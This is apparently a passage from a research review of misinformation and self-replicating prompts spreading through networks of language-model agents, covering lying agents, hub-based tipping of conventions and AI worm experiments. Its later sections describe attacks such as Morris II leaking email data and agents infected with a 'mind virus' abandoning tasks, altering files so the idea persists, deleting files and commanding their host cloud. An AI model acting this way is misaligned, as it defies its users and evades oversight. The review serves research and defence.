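Becker and colleagues' agents could rely on knowledge from their models' training. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *When Truth Is Distributed* by writing 120 stories in which an object moves between containers and each of five agents sees only some of the moves. The agents have to combine their reports to work out where the object ended up. Two agents see the last move. Both report it truthfully in the honest version, and one lies in the deceptive version.

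Teams of five agents, all running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5, discussed each story for three rounds. One agent lied in some runs and was honest in the others. At least three of the other four agreed on the right place in 72.5% of honest runs, but in only 14.2% of runs with a liar. When teams with a liar failed, the majority chose the wrong place about half the time and reached no answer the rest of the time. Grok 4.5 did best in the honest runs and worst in the runs with a liar, so a team's accuracy without a liar may be a poor guide to how well it resists one.

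Each account had one original source, and the other agents mentioned both accounts about equally often. Yet their statements endorsed the liar's account up to 70.7% of the time and the honest witness's about 25%. The content of the lies may explain the gap. The most damaging of the three kinds of lie that Yan and colleagues tried adds an extra move after the real last one. An agent could believe both witnesses by assuming the honest one missed that move, and it would then reach the wrong answer.

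One false report was enough to cause most of the harm. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness gave a report and left before the discussion. When the report contained nothing useful, the other four agents still found the right place in 93 of 120 runs, so they had enough evidence without the witness. When the report was false, they found the right place in 37.

### A claim on a shared web

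In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, a lie could spread through published articles as well as messages. Each team had one fabricator and five honest agents, and discussed 540 claims about invented things, such as products. In each of ten rounds, an agent read its contacts' messages, its own memory and the top three results from a searchable web shared by all the agents. When honest agents accepted a claim, they published articles supporting it.

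When asked with no other information, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 34% and 96% of them, depending on the model and the network. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Everyone to everyone | Tree | Two communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
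| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

For most models, the network made little difference to how many agents accepted a claim. The shared web probably explains this, because an agent several steps from the fabricator could still find the fabricator's article. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing. Many agents may therefore have picked up the claim directly from the fabricator rather than from one another.

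Adding fabricators raised acceptance of false claims only slightly. With five honest agents running Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 84.4% with one fabricator and 88.5% with five. The agents, all copies of one model, tended to accept or reject a claim together, and about 82% of the claims were accepted by all five. Most of the remaining rejections were of claims that the model rejected no matter how many sources repeated them. These results don't fit a model of independent exposures, in which five fabricators, each with an 84% chance of convincing an agent, would have convinced practically everyone. They also don't fit a threshold model that requires several contacts.

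Acceptance also depended on the content of the claim. Averaged over four Qwen models, agents accepted 98% of the most plausible claims and 82% of the impossible ones. By subject, they accepted 98% of claims about commerce and 72% of those about mathematics. Because the claims were about invented things, nothing on the web directly contradicted them. A falsehood that has to compete with true reports might spread less.

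### Whether debate corrects errors

Debate can correct an error when agents have some other way to judge the claim. When at least two of the three agents had read the false passage, Becker and colleagues found that debate beat the separate vote by up to 24 points, or 29 under the consensus rule. Debate helped GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on all three tasks. It helped Llama 3.3 70B on the ethics questions and, when all three agents were misinformed, on the factual ones, but did worse than the vote on the sentence task.

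The recovery was far from complete. Teams in which everyone had read the passage were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single uninformed agent. In teams of five, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. When the uninformed majority won, it was mostly by outvoting the misinformed agents.

True information sometimes had an advantage over false information. On the sentence task, Becker and colleagues gave one of the three agents a helpful true passage, which produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25–28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on the factual questions, where GLM-4.7-Flash showed no gap.

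In Yan and colleagues' stories, where agents had no relevant outside knowledge, discussion strengthened whatever the first reports suggested. About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceived teams appeared as soon as the agents read those reports. Three rounds of discussion then raised the share of honest teams with a correct majority by 10.8 percentage points and the share of deceived teams with a wrong majority by 15.8 points.

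Yan and colleagues showed the transcripts to three observers who had seen none of the moves, and found them more cautious than the original participants but no better at finding the right place. A majority of the observers chose the wrong place in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, and the right place in 32 runs, compared with 31. When observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but right ones also became less common. Adding observers could still help an operator who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

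Further discussion did not weaken belief in an established falsehood in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* either. The researchers removed the fabricator after the fifth round and let the honest agents continue. By the tenth round, acceptance had changed by less than one point at every level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This resembles the hysteresis of threshold models. However, the fabricator's articles and the agents' memories remained, so the test does not show whether conversation alone would have sustained the claim.

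### Sparse and dense teams

If links carry both errors and corrections, a team might do best with an intermediate number of links. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, using six GPT-3.5 agents and a multiple-choice benchmark. They started with a network linking every agent to every other and removed links at random until only a chain remained. On 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, they forced one agent to give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's final answer changed. On 500 that the team had answered wrongly, they gave one agent the right answer.

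A wrong answer had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the full network. A right answer had 10.5% more effect in the full network than in the chain. These figures give less weight to agents with many links, so the raw differences were probably larger. Accuracy was highest at intermediate densities, but the advantage was modest. In a later comparison with GPT-4o on six benchmarks, average accuracy was 85.3% in random networks, 84.5% in chains and 82.2% in full networks.

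Chataigner and colleagues found the opposite for biased answers, which changed the most decisions in chains and rings. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues planted an adversarial prompt in one agent, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their performance. In a chain, one agent can be the only source for everyone after it, so the damage may depend heavily on where the error starts and whether the next agent challenges it.

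*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of network shape, put one attacker in a team of six GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the average accuracy of the five normal agents after ten rounds.

| Network | True-or-false facts | Commonsense questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Ring | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Tree | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
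| Star | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| Everyone to everyone | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

Accuracy on the factual statements started between 93% and 95% in every network, then fell much further in the star than in the chain. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected teams are more vulnerable, but the number of links does not explain how the networks ranked. The full network has the most links and came second on facts and first on mathematics. The mathematics results hardly differed between networks, perhaps because each agent could work out the answer and check what it was told.

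Later results on other kinds of failure also suggest that no layout is safest for every team. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), agents running Qwen3-VL carried out harmful tasks most often in a star layout, while those running Llama 70B did so most often when all agents were linked to one another. Agents running GPT-5.4 did so at most 3% of the time in any layout. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which tested faulty messages between agents, switching to a flat layout fixed 19–27% of failed runs, while switching the model fixed less than 5%.

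*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between layouts in how preferences spread. Three DeepSeek agents judged one another's answers and shifted towards the styles of reasoning that won, such as working step by step. Along a chain, the preference almost vanished, scoring 0.0126 after three steps. When every agent judged every other, their styles became 0.9–1.6% less diverse on an entropy measure.

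But the chain score multiplies three shifts that are each well below one, so it would be small whatever the agents did. In one control, Liu replaced the judges with coin flips and measured an average shift of 0.169 per step, compared with 0.149 for real judges from three model families. Three coin-flip steps would give a score of about 0.005, which would also look like a fading preference. Liu's epidemic threshold has a similar problem because the matrix of influences has ones on its diagonal, so any mutual influence pushes its largest eigenvalue above one. The coin flips gave 1.19. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the spread of a preference from random drift.

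### Links that check and links that infect

Niu and colleagues turned the trade-off between accuracy and contagion into a calculation. An agent with *k* links compares its own answer with those of its *k* contacts and takes the majority. If each answer is right with probability 0.65, independently of the others, and *n* = *k* + 1 is odd, the majority is right with probability

*Q* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) 0.65^*j* 0.35^(*n* − *j*), summed over all *j* greater than *n*/2.

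With two links, for example, the majority of three answers is right 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 72% of the time. In this model, each additional pair of links increases accuracy, but by less than the pair before.

The links also carry errors. With 0.12 exposures per link, as before, the invasion factor is 0.12*qk*, where *q* is the agents' susceptibility. The table shows both effects for 32 agents with equal numbers of links.

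| Links per agent | Accuracy of the majority | Invasion factor, *q* = 1/3 | Invasion factor, *q* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 87% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94% | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 30 | 96% | 1.20 | 2.40 |

An operator who wants 90% accuracy needs at least 16 links per agent. At a susceptibility of 1/3, the invasion factor stays below one only with fewer than 25 links per agent, so the operator can choose between 16 and 24. At 2/3, no network meets both requirements, and the operator would have to make the agents less susceptible or accept lower accuracy. At 1/6, the invasion factor stays below one even if every agent is linked to every other.

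Niu and colleagues also prove that giving every agent the same number of links is the best choice here. A network's largest eigenvalue is at least its average number of links per agent, which is at least the minimum. If every agent needs at least 16 links, the eigenvalue can't be below 16, and it is exactly 16 when every agent has 16 links. Hubs would increase the eigenvalue, and so the risk, without helping the least connected agents reach 16.

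The accuracy part of the calculation depends heavily on the agents answering independently. Suppose that on half of the tasks all the agents rely on the same source and give the same answer. On those tasks the majority is right only 65% of the time, however many agents vote. Overall accuracy could then never exceed 82.5%, so no number of links would achieve the 90% target. Copies of one model that read the same documents may be close to this case.

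The two halves also make different assumptions about how agents change their minds. An agent that takes a majority vote among 17 answers needs many contacts to change its mind, as in a threshold model, whereas a single message can convert an agent in the contagion half. If agents counted votes, one false claim would rarely spread, and the upper limit on links would be too strict. The limit also disappears when senders have a fixed communication budget.

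### Six agents and one seed

Niu and colleagues tested contagion among six copies of grok-4.3, using 36 invented questions with two possible answers each. They planted one false answer and connected the agents in a ring, in a denser network where each had four contacts, or in a network where every agent was connected to every other. They followed 12 of the questions until the false answer stopped spreading.

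| Contacts per agent | New infections in the first step | Share of exposed contacts that adopted | Share of the other five agents ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The share of agents that adopted the false answer stayed at one-third because of the test's design. Each agent had a private source with the right answer and a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, while the false report had a stated reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher number and answered "unsure" when they tied. Two of the six private sources were below 80%, so the agents with those sources adopted the false answer. The test confirms that extra links create extra exposures, but it does not measure how easily grok-4.3 adopts a false claim in ordinary work.

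The same rule explains why the spread levelled off. In the ring, an agent with a better source could block the false answer from reaching a vulnerable one. When each agent had four or five contacts, the false answer reached every vulnerable agent, so adding more links did not spread it further.

The first-step results fit simple contagion, because one infected contact was enough to spread the claim and infections rose in proportion to the number of links. A complex contagion with the same 33% adoption rate after one contact would produce the same results, because with a single seed, every agent exposed in the first step has exactly one infected contact. The first step therefore can't show whether a second infected contact would raise adoption, for example to 90%, or leave it at 33%.

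In later steps, an agent could have been exposed to two infected contacts at once, but the design and the reported totals imply that this happened in only four of the 420 decisions. All four involved agents whose own source was at least as reliable as the false report, and none adopted it. The queries listed newly infected contacts, so they also provide little evidence on whether silent contacts would have weakened the claim, as a fraction rule predicts.

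A test of reinforcement would need at least two seeds with contacts in common. If each exposure had an independent one-third chance of success, about 56% of the agents that read both seeds would adopt the claim (1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56). A higher figure would be evidence of reinforcement.

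## Simulated populations: hubs and committed agents

A team of six agents is too small to have real hubs, so researchers simulate thousands of agents to see whether a few well-connected ones can sway a large population. Much of this work is about conventions rather than false claims. It uses the naming game, a task in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word.

### The naming game

In each meeting, two agents choose a word at the same time. In the version for language models, both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last few meetings and uses it to guess what its next partner will choose. No word is worth more than another, and nobody tells the agents that they belong to a larger population.

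Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with live models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. At first the agents copied each other readily. After one meeting, Llama 3.1 70B kept its letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched and dropped it 97.3% of the time if it hadn't, so a single mismatch was usually enough to change its choice.

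Agents with more experience were less likely to switch letters, but the size of this effect depended on the letter. An agent that had matched on M and then met a partner who chose Q stayed with M 16% of the time, while an agent in the reverse situation stayed with Q only 6% of the time. Differences like this add up over many meetings, so groups tended towards M even though agents with empty memories chose both letters about equally often.

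Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always chose another. The critical mass, which is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention, ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent among 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. For comparison, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten groups that found a critical mass of about 25%.

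### Replacing the model with a table

Live models are too slow and expensive for simulating large networks. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), for example, used them to play the naming game on networks of only 16 agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this problem by measuring each model's behaviour once and storing the results.

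When two agents each choose between two words, their meeting has four possible outcomes. An agent that remembers up to five meetings has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. A simulated agent looks up its memory in this table and picks a word at random using the recorded probabilities. In a population of 10,000, one round has 10,000 meetings and 20,000 decisions, so querying the model live would take more calls in one round than the table has entries.

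The replacement's results closely matched those of live models. The replacement works because an agent in this game has no information except its memory. Baumann and Starnini could replace their simulated agents with a table for the same reason. An agent that reads long documents has far too many possible contexts for this method.

In small simulated groups, a word that gains an early lead by chance often wins. Chance matters less as groups grow, and above a certain size every group that reaches agreement picks the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest population shown and all of them in the largest. An operator who tested a few dozen agents might therefore expect two possible outcomes when a large deployment has only one.

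### Committed agents at hubs

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 of these simulated agents on networks. They used the tables for four models from 2024 and early 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and 11 word pairs, such as "she" and "he".

The simulations used four kinds of network. In the well-mixed network, any agent can meet any other. In the regular one, every agent has exactly four contacts. In the other two, every agent has at least four contacts and some have more. With 10,000 agents, the slightly unequal network averages 4.8 contacts per agent, and the very unequal one averages 8.6, with hubs that have up to 100.

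Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in agreement on one word and measured the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that overturned that word in at least half of the runs. They put the committed agents at the best-connected positions, at random positions or at the least-connected ones. The table gives the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions, along with the share of all link ends those agents hold, which follows from the networks' degree distributions.

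| Position of committed agents | Very unequal network: share of agents needed | Share of link ends | Slightly unequal network: share of agents needed | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Random | 16% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Least connected | 35% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

On the very unequal network, an attacker needs about a sixth as many committed agents at hubs as at random positions to tip the population. But the share of link ends that belong to committed agents at the tipping point hardly changes with position. Each meeting in the simulation takes place over a randomly chosen link, so this share is the chance that an agent's next partner is committed. The typical population tipped when about one meeting in six was with a committed agent, whether the committed agents were a few hubs or many poorly connected agents. An operator who wants to know how close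 a network is to tipping should therefore count conversations with committed agents as well as the agents themselves.

### Two reasons a hub can matter

A hub may matter because it meets more agents or because it is unusually easy or hard to convert. The simulation isolates the effect of meetings, since every agent uses the same table however many contacts it has. It also doesn't test how hard it is to make a hub committed, because the committed agents are in place from the start. The 3% result therefore applies to an attacker who already controls the hubs.

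In epidemic models, a hub's many contacts also make it easy to infect, but whether this holds for language models depends on the hub's response curve. Baumann and Starnini's well-connected agents tipped at a smaller fraction of their contacts than less connected ones, but at a larger number of contacts. The hub's model also matters. In the sarcasm test by Laustsen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's average influence score as the listener was 0.28, compared with 0.89 for Gemma 3 27B. An operator might make a hub much harder to convert by changing its model, without removing any links.

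Hubs meet far more often than other agents but reach agreement only somewhat sooner. When populations on the very unequal network started without a convention, hubs had about 12.6 times as many meetings per round as the least-connected agents, but the least-connected agents typically took only 1.5 times as many rounds to reach the same rate of successful meetings. A hub can't agree with all its partners while they still disagree among themselves, so its progress depends on theirs. Early on, a few poorly connected agents got ahead by settling on a word with their regular partners.

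Passaro and colleagues tested whether lasting relationships gave hubs an extra advantage by reshuffling all the links before every meeting while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same. By the time 80% of meetings succeeded, the hubs' lead was almost the same as without reshuffling, so the number of meetings was enough to explain it.

### Superspreaders

A superspreader causes far more infections than the average agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counted who infected whom in 12 runs with live models from 2025 and 2026. Each run had 30 agents connected only through documents their users shared. Of the infected agents, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run.

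Some of this concentration would arise by chance. Every infection after the first few cases has one source, so infected agents cause slightly less than one further infection each on average. If each infected agent were expected to cause 0.9 infections, about 41% would still infect nobody and the top 20% would cause about 53% of transmissions. The observed concentration is higher, but not overwhelmingly. Timing may also contribute, because agents infected early have more uninfected readers left.

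A document can also act as a hub, which a map showing only agents would leave out. In one run, a single file led to 22 of the 30 infections, either directly or through its readers, and it was still infecting new readers after 41 time steps.

### Exceptions and the effect of the network

Conventions varied widely around the medians, and controlling the hubs was neither always necessary nor always enough to overturn one. Llama agents abandoned "her" for "his" and "short" for "tall" without any committed agents. For most of Llama's other word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn the less favoured word, wherever they were placed. Some conventions among QwQ agents were almost impossible to overturn. Replacing one of the words in the pair "gay" and "straight" required 98% of agents to be committed, even when they were placed at hubs, while replacing the other required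 0.1%.

The next table shows how the critical mass varies across networks when committed agents are placed at random. The favoured word is the one a well-mixed population tends to choose when it starts without a convention. Each figure is a median over word pairs, excluding conventions that collapsed on their own.

| Model | Word to overturn | Regular | Slightly unequal | Very unequal | Well mixed |
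|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | favoured | 12% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | less favoured | 5% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | favoured | 13% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | less favoured | 10% | 12% | 19% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | favoured | 42% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | less favoured | 7% | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | favoured | 31% | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | less favoured | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

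The well-mixed population was the hardest to tip for GPT-4o, for Phi-4, and for QwQ-32B's less favoured words. A test in which any agent can meet any other would therefore overstate how robust these agents are on a real network. Llama's favoured words show the reverse pattern, and the two remaining rows show no clear trend.

Fixed contacts may explain why sparse networks are often easier to tip. If 13% of agents are committed and each agent has four contacts, about one agent in 12 has at least two committed contacts by chance. Such an agent meets promoters of the new word in at least half of its interactions, and once it converts, it keeps influencing the same neighbours. In a well-mixed population, every agent meets committed agents at the same low average rate. This explanation doesn't account for Llama's results, so an operator would still have to test each model on the intended network.

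The network also affects how populations first form conventions. For three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when well mixed and slowest on the regular network. QwQ agents with four contacts each took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as in the well-mixed population, but those with 16 contacts took at most 1.8 times as long. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. In one of the exceptions, 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "she" in every well-mixed run and "he" in every run on the regular network.

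Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed in well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more, but always did on the regular and slightly unequal networks. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links, these populations no longer agreed. So networks with the same number of contacts per agent can behave differently depending on whether agents keep the same contacts.

### Indirect tipping

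A population may resist one alternative to its convention but still adopt another. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for every pair of words within several small sets, using well-mixed populations of four open-weight models. The critical mass could differ greatly between the two directions of a pair. In one pair, 3% of agents could move a DeepSeek population from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63%.

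An attacker can sometimes exploit these differences by going through a third word. Suppose that moving a population directly from A to B takes 50% of agents, but moving it from A to C takes 15% and from C to B takes 20%. The same group can carry out both steps, so the attacker needs only 20%. Flint and colleagues found some routes that made a change possible when no direct attempt could. But fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word had a lower total than the direct change, where the total is the sum of the shares needed at each step (35% in this example). A few words were the intermediate step on many of the routes with low totals, so a defender could watch those words.

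Sometimes the population doesn't have to adopt the intermediate word. In one Qwen population, changing the convention directly required 17% of agents to be committed. A committed group of 14% succeeded by promoting a third word just long enough to unsettle the existing convention, then switching to its target word. This was possible for fewer than one in five changes. If the group switched too late, the intermediate word could become the convention instead.

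With three words available, the committed agents could also stop early in 66–84% of the cases where a direct change was possible, because the population finished the change by itself. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the same kind of persistence for beliefs. Removing the attackers may therefore come too late to prevent the change.

### From conventions to factual claims

An agent in the naming game plays well when it drops its own word for its partner's, but accepting a partner's false claim is a mistake. Agents can check factual claims against documents, calculations or their own knowledge, and the game doesn't model that evidence. The critical mass of 3% at hubs therefore doesn't estimate how many lying agents it takes to establish a falsehood.

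Evidence could make a false claim harder to spread. Agents with better sources, like those that blocked the false answer in the six-agent test by Niu and colleagues, resemble committed agents that hold the true answer. The game may be a better guide when agents can't check a claim, although they can still withhold judgment, which the game doesn't allow.

Central agents probably also have an advantage in spreading factual claims, because they reach more agents. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let live agents build a network while answering questions, then fixed the links and followed the agents' answers for five rounds. Hallucinations spread faster and further from central agents than from agents at the edge, where they often stayed contained. True evidence also spread better from the centre.

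Hubs can therefore help or harm accuracy, depending on which agents become hubs. In these networks, agents assigned to explain answers became more central than agents assigned to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks* (2025) models errors that arise as information passes along a network, and at some densities it finds the least misinformation in hub-heavy networks. That model contains no language models or attackers, but it illustrates how an operator might increase misinformation by removing hubs.

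The simulations apply most directly to real conventions, such as a message format, a price level or the choice of which story to amplify. Committed agents can change such a convention just by repeating the same ordinary choice, without false claims or injected instructions, so a filter that looks for lies or malicious text would have nothing to detect.

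## Laboratory tests of self-replicating prompts

A self-replicating prompt can start with a single agent, because every agent it infects can help spread it. An attacker who wants to overturn a convention, by contrast, usually has to control a share of the agents from the start. Researchers have tested self-replicating prompts in closed laboratories since 2024. The early prompts spread as exact copies, while some later ones spread as ideas that agents put into their own words.

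### Email assistants

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested a worm called Morris II on assistants that draft their users' emails. Each assistant keeps past emails in a retrieval store and reads the most relevant ones before it writes. An infected email can sit in the store until the assistant retrieves it. If the assistant then copies the infected text into its draft, the text enters the recipient's store, together with private details from the sender's emails.

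Cohen and colleagues used the emails of 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company, storing about 100 messages for each. When Gemini 1.5 Flash read 20 stored emails before replying to a message or expanding a draft, about a fifth of its outputs contained the complete infection. The researchers therefore expect the worm to reach one new assistant for every five emails a user handles.

That rate may depend on how small the stores were. Even a random selection of 20 emails from a store of 100 would include the infected email 20% of the time. An assistant that reads 20 emails from a store of 10,000 might retrieve the infected email far less often.

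Once an assistant had retrieved the infected email, it almost always copied it. More than 90% of 20-assistant chains still carried the exact text and some private data up to the eleventh hop, which implies a failure rate of about 1% per hop. By the twentieth hop, 40% to 80% still did, depending on how many other emails each assistant read. The test skipped the retrieval step, so it measured how well the text survives copying but not how fast it would spread through a company.

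### An infection equation for images

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that talk in pairs about images. In each round, half the agents ask a question and the other half answer. The questioner picks an image from its album, and the answerer adds it to its own. The researchers planted an altered image that agents tended to pick and that made them produce harmful text.

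Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. A carrier that asks a question passes the image to a clean partner with probability β, and each carrier loses the image with probability γ per round, for example when newer images push it out of the album. Among *N* agents, there are *N*/2 conversations per round. A conversation creates a new carrier only if the questioner carries the image, the answerer doesn't, and the transfer succeeds, which has probability β*c*(1 − *c*). The share of carriers therefore changes at the rate

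d*c*/dt = ½β*c*(1 − *c*) − γ*c*.

This is the SIS equation with a transmission rate of β/2. The reproduction number is β/(2γ), so the image spreads if β is greater than 2γ. The share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the reproduction number is four and 75% of agents end up as carriers. If agents lost the image four times as often, the reproduction number would fall to one and the image would die out.

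Album size affects γ because a small album fills up quickly. In populations of 256 agents with one seed, 44–56% of agents were producing the harmful text in round 16 when albums held two images, compared with 78–90% when they held ten.

In some failed attacks, the image kept spreading, but the agents carrying it stopped producing the harmful text. An operator who looked only for harmful output would have missed those agents.

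In the largest simulation, the image infected almost all of one million agents in about 30 rounds. Gu and colleagues describe the attack as starting from one agent, but they seeded this run with 1,024 to save computing time. Starting from one would take at least 14 more rounds by their equation, in which the time needed grows with the logarithm of the population. The equation slightly overstates the speed because it treats growth as continuous. When every transfer succeeds and no agent recovers, the number of carriers at first grows by half each round, so a thousandfold increase takes 17 rounds rather than 14.

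These results come from conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. Software copied the image exactly, any two agents could meet, and the agents ran small models such as LLaVA-1.5. Gu and colleagues also tried instructions written as text for comparison, and these infected none of the agents.

### Teams and simulated towns

Lee and Tiwari got instructions to spread among agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In teams whose agents saw only part of the message history, an instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-replicating version could reach the whole team.

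The researchers also had 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talk in random pairs in a simulated town, starting with one infected agent. The number of infected agents grew roughly exponentially at first, then levelled off when few clean agents remained. The SIS and SIR models predict this pattern for the early part of an outbreak.

| Agents in the town | Turns until all were infected | Fewest turns possible |
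|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 40 | 9.7 | 6 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 6 |

The last column assumes that every infected agent converts a new partner in every turn, so infections double each turn. Lee and Tiwari found that the infection took fewer turns per agent in larger towns, and suggest that it spreads more efficiently there. But exponential growth produces this pattern even if the infection is no more contagious, because doubling the population adds only a few turns.

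The outbreak also depended on memory because, as with the image albums, agents recovered by forgetting. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, and when the memory system rated the instruction as unimportant, the infection died out after about three turns.

### Mind viruses in a coding team

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied both text that agents copy and ideas that they can adopt and restate. Their first experiment used a team of six coding agents that shared a workspace, took tasks from a queue and could send each other private messages. Each agent had 30 turns. One agent started with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. The other five started with ordinary coding work and could record what mattered to them before their context was wiped.

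Two of the ideas were mostly harmless, namely that whales deserve protection and that the welfare of AI systems matters. The others were that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate the world. The harmless ideas spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, while the harmful ones generally spread only among the Gemini agents.

Infection could change what the team worked on. In one run, Haiku agents turned from their coding tasks to planning software for translating whale calls. In a run that used the idea of AI dominance, Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and altered files so that the idea would persist. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials the agents sent commands to the cloud system that hosted them.

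Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a layout in which the first agent could message only one teammate, who could message the rest. Adoption fell sharply, mostly because the idea did not spread past that teammate. Simple contagion predicts some of this decline. If an infected agent converts each contact half the time, a first agent linked to all five teammates converts 2.5 of them on average. In the two-hop layout, the first agent converts its only contact half the time, and that contact, if infected, converts an average of two of the other four, so the average total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

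The second agent may also have spread ideas less effectively than the first because it had coding tasks to do and no instructions to promote anything. The researchers had also tuned the ideas for the layout with direct links. The experiment shows that a bottleneck can protect a team, but not how much of the protection comes from the layout itself.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested whether an infection could survive many hops between agents. In each session, two agents with separate computers had ten turns each and could exchange messages. Their contexts were then wiped, so the infection could survive only in files. An agent that had become infected met a clean agent in the next session.

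Tracking every new infection would soon require thousands of sessions. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. With 20 meetings per hop, for example, ten infections at one hop would give each infected agent two meetings at the next. The share of meetings that led to infection estimates the transmission probability at that hop.

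Some tests used actions instead of ideas. The four actions ranged from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. The table shows what happened in meetings with different kinds of infected agent. The configuration file is the file that the software loads into the agent's system prompt.

| Infected agent | Infected its partner | Failed because of the infected agent | Failed because of the partner |
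|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, configuration file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The difference between 55% and 17% arises mostly because agents that had saved the text in another file often overlooked or ignored it after the wipe and never mentioned it to their partners. When these failures are excluded, partners became infected in 71% of meetings with agents that held the text in the configuration file and in 55% of meetings with the others.

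### When an infection grows

Papadopoulos and colleagues' rule of thumb is that an infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* clean agents, because each infected agent then causes more than one new infection on average. The threshold is about 1.8 meetings (1/0.55) for agents infected through the configuration file and about 5.9 (1/0.17) for those infected through other files.

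| Clean agents met | New infections at *p* = 0.55 | New infections at *p* = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 3.30 | 1.02 |

An outbreak would include both kinds of agent. In the experiment, 88% of infected agents held the text in the configuration file and 12% elsewhere, so the average *p* was 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50. If that mix stayed the same from hop to hop, the infection would grow once agents met more than two others.

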